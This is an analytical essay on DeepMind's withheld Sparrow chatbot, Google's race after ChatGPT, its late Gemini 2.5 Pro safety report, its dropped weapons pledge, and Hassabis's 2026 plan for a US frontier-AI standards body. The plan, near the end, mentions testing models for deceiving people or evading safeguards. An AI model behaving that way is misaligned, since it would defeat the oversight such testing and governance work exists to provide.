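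Irving gave the most direct evidence that DeepMind was being prudent when he said it was holding Sparrow back because of its "biases and flaws of other types". He said this before ChatGPT came out, when DeepMind had no competitor's success to explain away. This partly makes up for not knowing when Hassabis made his remark to TIME about being right to be cautious, since the decision to hold Sparrow back was already months old by then. Hassabis defended the same approach to Axios, saying that developers could put safeguards "in place beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact". A private beta would have suited that policy, because limiting access is one of the precautions Weidinger and colleagues had recommended.

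A less flattering explanation is that DeepMind, a research laboratory, had no product to put Sparrow in and little freedom to launch one. Irving would not predict whether Sparrow would end up in a general assistant or a specialised service, and said "We're not close to there." The Decoder's *Google may use Deepmind's Sparrow as ChatGPT competitor* accepted that Google had real safety concerns but gave more weight to its search business. Google earns money from every page of search results, so even a profitable chatbot could leave the company worse off if people used it instead of searching.

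A former employee has since supported this view. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who had worked at DeepMind and now leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that his old team had built something close to ChatGPT a year early, under the name LMChat. He said that Google was too nervous to release it and that DeepMind was not allowed to launch anything that might hurt Google's business. Jay (2026) reported the post for Chinese readers in *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！*. Sottiaux works for a competitor and was recalling events from nearly five years before. He did not mention Sparrow, and the date he gave is too early for the version DeepMind published. But his account is plausible, because he co-wrote the 2021 paper on Gopher, Chinchilla's predecessor, and the Sparrow team took its method of prompting a model into conversation from that paper.

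Google's Jeff Dean has said that the company's own early chatbot did not always get things right by the standards of search and had some safety problems, according to Hindustan Times' *Google built ChatGPT-style chatbot before OpenAI, didn't release it because* (2026). His account fits both explanations, because a company whose main product is a search engine has a commercial reason as well as an ethical one to avoid wrong answers.

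Prudence explains why DeepMind held Sparrow back in September 2022 better than it explains why a release had become possible by January 2023. DeepMind had measured and published Sparrow's flaws, and Irving cited them at the time. By January, DeepMind had announced no progress on the five weak rules or the biases, and the obvious change was the success of ChatGPT. Hassabis came close to admitting that this mattered when he told Axios that "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics", though he insisted that Google had waited out of responsibility and not fear.

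### From Sparrow to a Google chatbot

The plan was already changing when Hassabis spoke to the Swiss newspaper NZZ at the World Economic Forum in Davos. In *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, published on 6 February, Fulterer (2023) asked him about a Google competitor to ChatGPT, which she said was now the job of Hassabis and his staff. He could not yet discuss it openly, but he indicated that it would draw on Google's store of organised knowledge and be able to quote its sources, as Sparrow did. He gave no date, but said they might start with a beta version and hoped it would be ready soon.

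Hassabis told her that he had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular. He also said that, as a researcher, he was a little disappointed that the best results came from brute-force increases in computing power and data, but that DeepMind would build on that method too. His disappointment fits a passage in Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him, *The Infinity Machine*, quoted in a LessWrong book review, which says that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as mere engineering. That attitude would make a laboratory slow to see even a good chatbot as a product.

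Hassabis was still worried about errors. He said a chatbot meant for entertainment can make things up without doing much harm, but he asked how many mistakes people would tolerate in medical advice. He added that an error rate of zero would be very hard to reach because nobody can test a learning system completely. Sparrow's record on medical advice shows that his worry was reasonable. The limits of testing also complicate his position, because a developer who wants to fix faults beforehand still has to decide how many to accept, and Hassabis did not give a number.

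DeepMind appears never to have run the Sparrow beta. Axios was still expecting a release in March 2023, but the chatbot Google launched that year was Bard. According to TechRadar's *What is Google Bard?*, Bard first ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, a language model from Google's own researchers.

It is hard to tell how much of Sparrow survived in Google's later systems. LaMDA already had similar safety rules and could look up information, so those features in a later Google chatbot may not have come from Sparrow. Sparrow was more distinctive in its training, which used separate judgements on each rule in reinforcement learning. LaMDA's developers had not done this. But OpenAI and Anthropic were also training chatbots on human preferences by then, so a similar method in a later Google system would not show that Google got it from Sparrow. The clearest personal link is Hassabis, who advised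 the Sparrow team and then ran the merged laboratory that built Google's next models.

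## What Google and DeepMind did in the race after ChatGPT

Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in late 2022 because it feared for its search business, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. It announced Bard in February 2023. In April, about five months after Hassabis had advised competitors not to move fast, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the new Google DeepMind. Patel introduced an interview with him, in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, by noting that Google had invented much of the core technology and was now relying on Hassabis to regain the lead.

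### "This is wartime"

Around the time of the merger, Hassabis told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, "This is wartime." He said that OpenAI and Microsoft, its main backer, had "parked the tanks on the lawn". The remark appears in the LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*. Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby argues that the incentives to release AI gradually "crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, and he leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. The reviewer is not convinced, because much of the book's evidence suggests that Altman and Musk started the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China.

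In a conversation at Stanford University on 22 May 2026, Hassabis said that with a magic wand he would have built AGI in a research facility, perhaps like the particle physics laboratory CERN, where the best scientists could criticise each other's ideas and understand each step before taking the next (transcript in McDowell, 2026). AGI might have arrived ten years later, but specialised systems like AlphaFold would have brought benefits in the meantime. He said that "chatbots changed that" because they turned language models into a commercial technology that companies could improve with engineering and money. In another interview, he said he would have preferred to leave AI in the laboratory for longer.

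This is hindsight, and it suits the head of a laboratory that was late with its own chatbot. It is also hard to reconcile with his decision to sell DeepMind partly to reach AGI sooner. But the idea is old. According to Mallaby, Hassabis used to imagine a secluded research centre where elite scientists would build safe superintelligence together, and OpenAI's founding in 2015 was a blow to people who shared that hope. Still, he chose to compete after ChatGPT.

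### Catching up twice

The merged laboratory released its first Gemini models in December 2023. By late 2025, Gemini 3 was outperforming every rival, and OpenAI, worried about ChatGPT's lead, declared its own code red.

Google's advantage was brief. At its I/O conference in May 2026 it promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro the following month, but missed that date and another in mid-July. By early August the model was still in testing, and Nolan counted three missed deadlines. Micah Hill-Smith, head of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told her that Google's best released model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

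Nobody at Google described the late release as a sign of caution. Three DeepMind engineers blamed it on the company's failure to prioritize coding. One said the company had been preoccupied with protecting search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and on agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company had to improve in both areas. Staff described 60-hour weeks and burnout.

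On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports directly to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, but did not take Hassabis's title. In a memo printed in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Hassabis told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". *Forget the chatbot wars* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in April he had told a London audience of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered much more than the commercial race.

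His explanation is believable but probably incomplete. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time, and others saw a transfer of power from London to the company's Californian headquarters. Google denied this and described his new role as expanded. Either way, he has more time to argue for caution and less control over what Google releases. In his memo, Kavukcuoglu promised to build AI responsibly and added that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity".

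Google's position improved again in the autumn. It released Gemini 4 in October 2026, and that month Artificial Analysis, which had ranked the company low in August, ranked one version first. As of early December, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest public models.

### A release without a safety report

By 2025 Google had promised three times to publish safety information about its models: at the White House in July 2023, under a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies that October, and at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025) describe the terms in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. The White House pledge applied to every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. For each, Google was to publish its safety evaluations, the results of attempts to make the model misbehave, and the model's significant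 limitations and effects on fairness and bias. In Seoul, Google also agreed to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in assessing the risks. It could withhold details that would increase the danger or, in some cases, reveal sensitive commercial information.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". By that description the model almost certainly fell under the White House pledge, but Google published no model card, the document in which a developer reports how it built and tested a model. On 2 April a spokesperson said the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government AI safety institutes had examined the model. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

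Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. One AI governance specialist called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google published a longer report in late June.

In August, the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter about this delay, signed by 60 British lawmakers. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reported that the lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" and said the card contained no substantive detail on outside evaluations. They wanted Google to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and to disclose who outside the company tested each model and when.

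Google DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models go through rigorous checks, including by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This finally answered the question about the institute, but the company did not say when the institute had done its work or what it had found.

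Whether Google broke its promise depends largely on what counts as a release. Google called the early version a "preview" and said in May that it would publish a detailed report with the final version. If the duty to report begins with the final version, Google has a defence. The lawmakers asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Their definition is better because people who use a preview encounter the same faults as later customers, and because a company could otherwise delay its obligation by calling a release a preview.

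Google's known failure was in reporting its tests late. There is no evidence that it skipped them, so it may have taken the care Hassabis had called for, but for three weeks outsiders had only its word for that. OpenAI also published the card for its Deep Research system weeks late that year, and it declined to write a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not a frontier model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later, but that developers of generative AI were doing roughly that. Perrigo had explained Facebook's slogan in almost the same terms.

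### The red lines

When Google bought DeepMind, it accepted red lines that included a pledge not to use the laboratory's technology for military purposes. Outsiders have never been able to tell how binding that pledge was. Google was reported at the time to have agreed to set up an independent ethics board to protect the red lines. When Perrigo asked whether this board existed, Hassabis would neither confirm nor deny it, saying it was "all confidential", according to TIME. He added that DeepMind's ethics structure had "evolved" since the sale. A board of some kind does seem to have met. Mallaby describes a gathering at Musk's company SpaceX, and the *Book review* identifies it as a meeting of DeepMind's safety board. In Mallaby's account, Musk and another guest, Hoffman, heard DeepMind's plans there and then used what they had heard against Hassabis.

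DeepMind was more open about its Institutional Review Committee, the internal board that had discussed Chinchilla. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired it, and its members came from every part of the company. If they disagreed, DeepMind's executives made the final decision. The committee could therefore restrain DeepMind's researchers, but it had no evident power over Google. In years of talks with Alphabet, DeepMind had sought an independent legal structure that would prevent any single company from controlling its AI. Alphabet ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported. Hassabis did not deny this to TIME, but he played down any suggestion that the existing arrangement worried him. When asked what would happen if DeepMind's leaders disagreed with Alphabet's or if somebody crossed a red line, Ibrahim said, "We haven't had that issue yet."

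In 2018, after a backlash against its work on a Pentagon contract called Project Maven, Google had also publicly pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that language in February 2025. That April, Perrigo pointed out to Hassabis that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries, and asked whether he had compromised to have a chance at AGI.

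"No, I don't think so," Hassabis replied. He said that the world had become much more dangerous, that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted any more, and that Google needed to work with governments. He also argued that capable models were now freely available for any use. Google would focus on work it was especially suited to, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because Google still had to respect international law and human rights, and the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

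The argument about danger is serious, and a person can reasonably conclude that a democracy's armed forces should have good AI. But it supports changing the principles, and Hassabis used it while denying that they had changed. A red line rules out a use whatever its benefits. Google removed the prohibition and kept the weighing of benefits against harms, which leaves each decision to a company that may profit from it. The point about free models has the same weakness as his similar reason for publishing Chinchilla, that other people already knew the method. If Google's best models were no better than the free ones, the Pentagon would have little reason to buy them.

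In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, which includes uses that DeepMind's red lines would have excluded. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter urging Pichai to reconsider because of the danger of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, dismissed the restrictions in the contract as "meaningless weasel words" and said he was "incredibly ashamed".

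In May, some of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition, the first formal attempt at a leading AI laboratory, according to Nolan. She traces the campaign to the removal of the weapons pledge the year before. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, the British conciliation service. They have since argued over which employees the union would represent, though Google says it is negotiating in good faith. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June over the Pentagon agreement. He said he had spent months arguing against such a deal inside the company and had tried to persuade Jeff Dean, then its chief scientist.

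Refusing would have hurt Google's business. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, while Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. Anthropic's treatment makes Google's decision easier to understand, but its example shows that a laboratory could refuse. The case does not quite answer the question Ibrahim avoided, because Hassabis had publicly defended the change in policy and there is no sign that DeepMind's leaders opposed Alphabet's leaders. It does show that the red lines depended on Google's management wanting to keep them.

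### From advice to a proposal for regulation

Hassabis kept warning about AI throughout these years, but what he asked for changed. In March 2023 he told Axios that developers have to be "bold and responsible" and should use the scientific method to understand a system before releasing it. Like the remark about moving fast, this advice was open to each company's interpretation, and the word "bold" made it easier to follow during a race.

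At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis said that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe. He thought that rules would work only if most countries accepted them, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, but he had no specific plan for getting them to do so. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's declaration, and Google dropped its weapons pledge the same month.

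At Stanford in May 2026, Hassabis explained why advice was not enough. He described the laboratories as caught in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each participant does better by acting selfishly even though all would gain from cooperating. A laboratory that takes longer to make its model safe loses ground to one that releases without waiting, so every laboratory has a reason to hurry. He called the result a "race to the bottom". He wanted the government to step in, but with rules that could change quickly, since regulation written two years earlier would almost certainly address the wrong risks. The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"* (2026) reported that he also said in the talk that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade.

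If Hassabis is right about the dilemma, his appeal to competitors in TIME had little chance of working, because a company that followed it would have been at a disadvantage. The argument also excuses Google and everyone else in the race, but it applies only to precautions that slow a company down or lose it customers. A company that has already tested its model loses very little by publishing the results on the day of release.

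On 14 July 2026 he published a plan. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision. The industry would provide most of the money, and independent technical experts would sit on the board. It would work as follows:

- The body would choose a set of benchmarks and regularly update them. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", wherever its developer was based and whether or not anyone could download it. Weaker models would be exempt.
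- Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safeguards.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.
- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the leading laboratories.

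Hassabis was now far more specific than he had been in TIME. He had named an institution, a review period and a penalty for failure, and had accepted that a slowdown might be necessary. He told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He had briefed the Trump administration, whose response he called "very positive", and said that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed with the general direction. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had separately called for a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

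The plan has gaps. Hassabis did not say what finding should trigger a slowdown, or how the body would make an unwilling laboratory take part. Laboratories would help design the first tests of their own models, although he wanted the body to develop independent tests later. Its main sanction, exclusion from the American market, would do little about a model that anyone can download from abroad, yet he told Axios that open models beyond any government's control could have dangerous abilities within 18 months. He listed model cards among the good practices that laboratories would "be encouraged to adopt", so a company that released a model without one, as Google did in March 2025, would not necessarily break the new rules.
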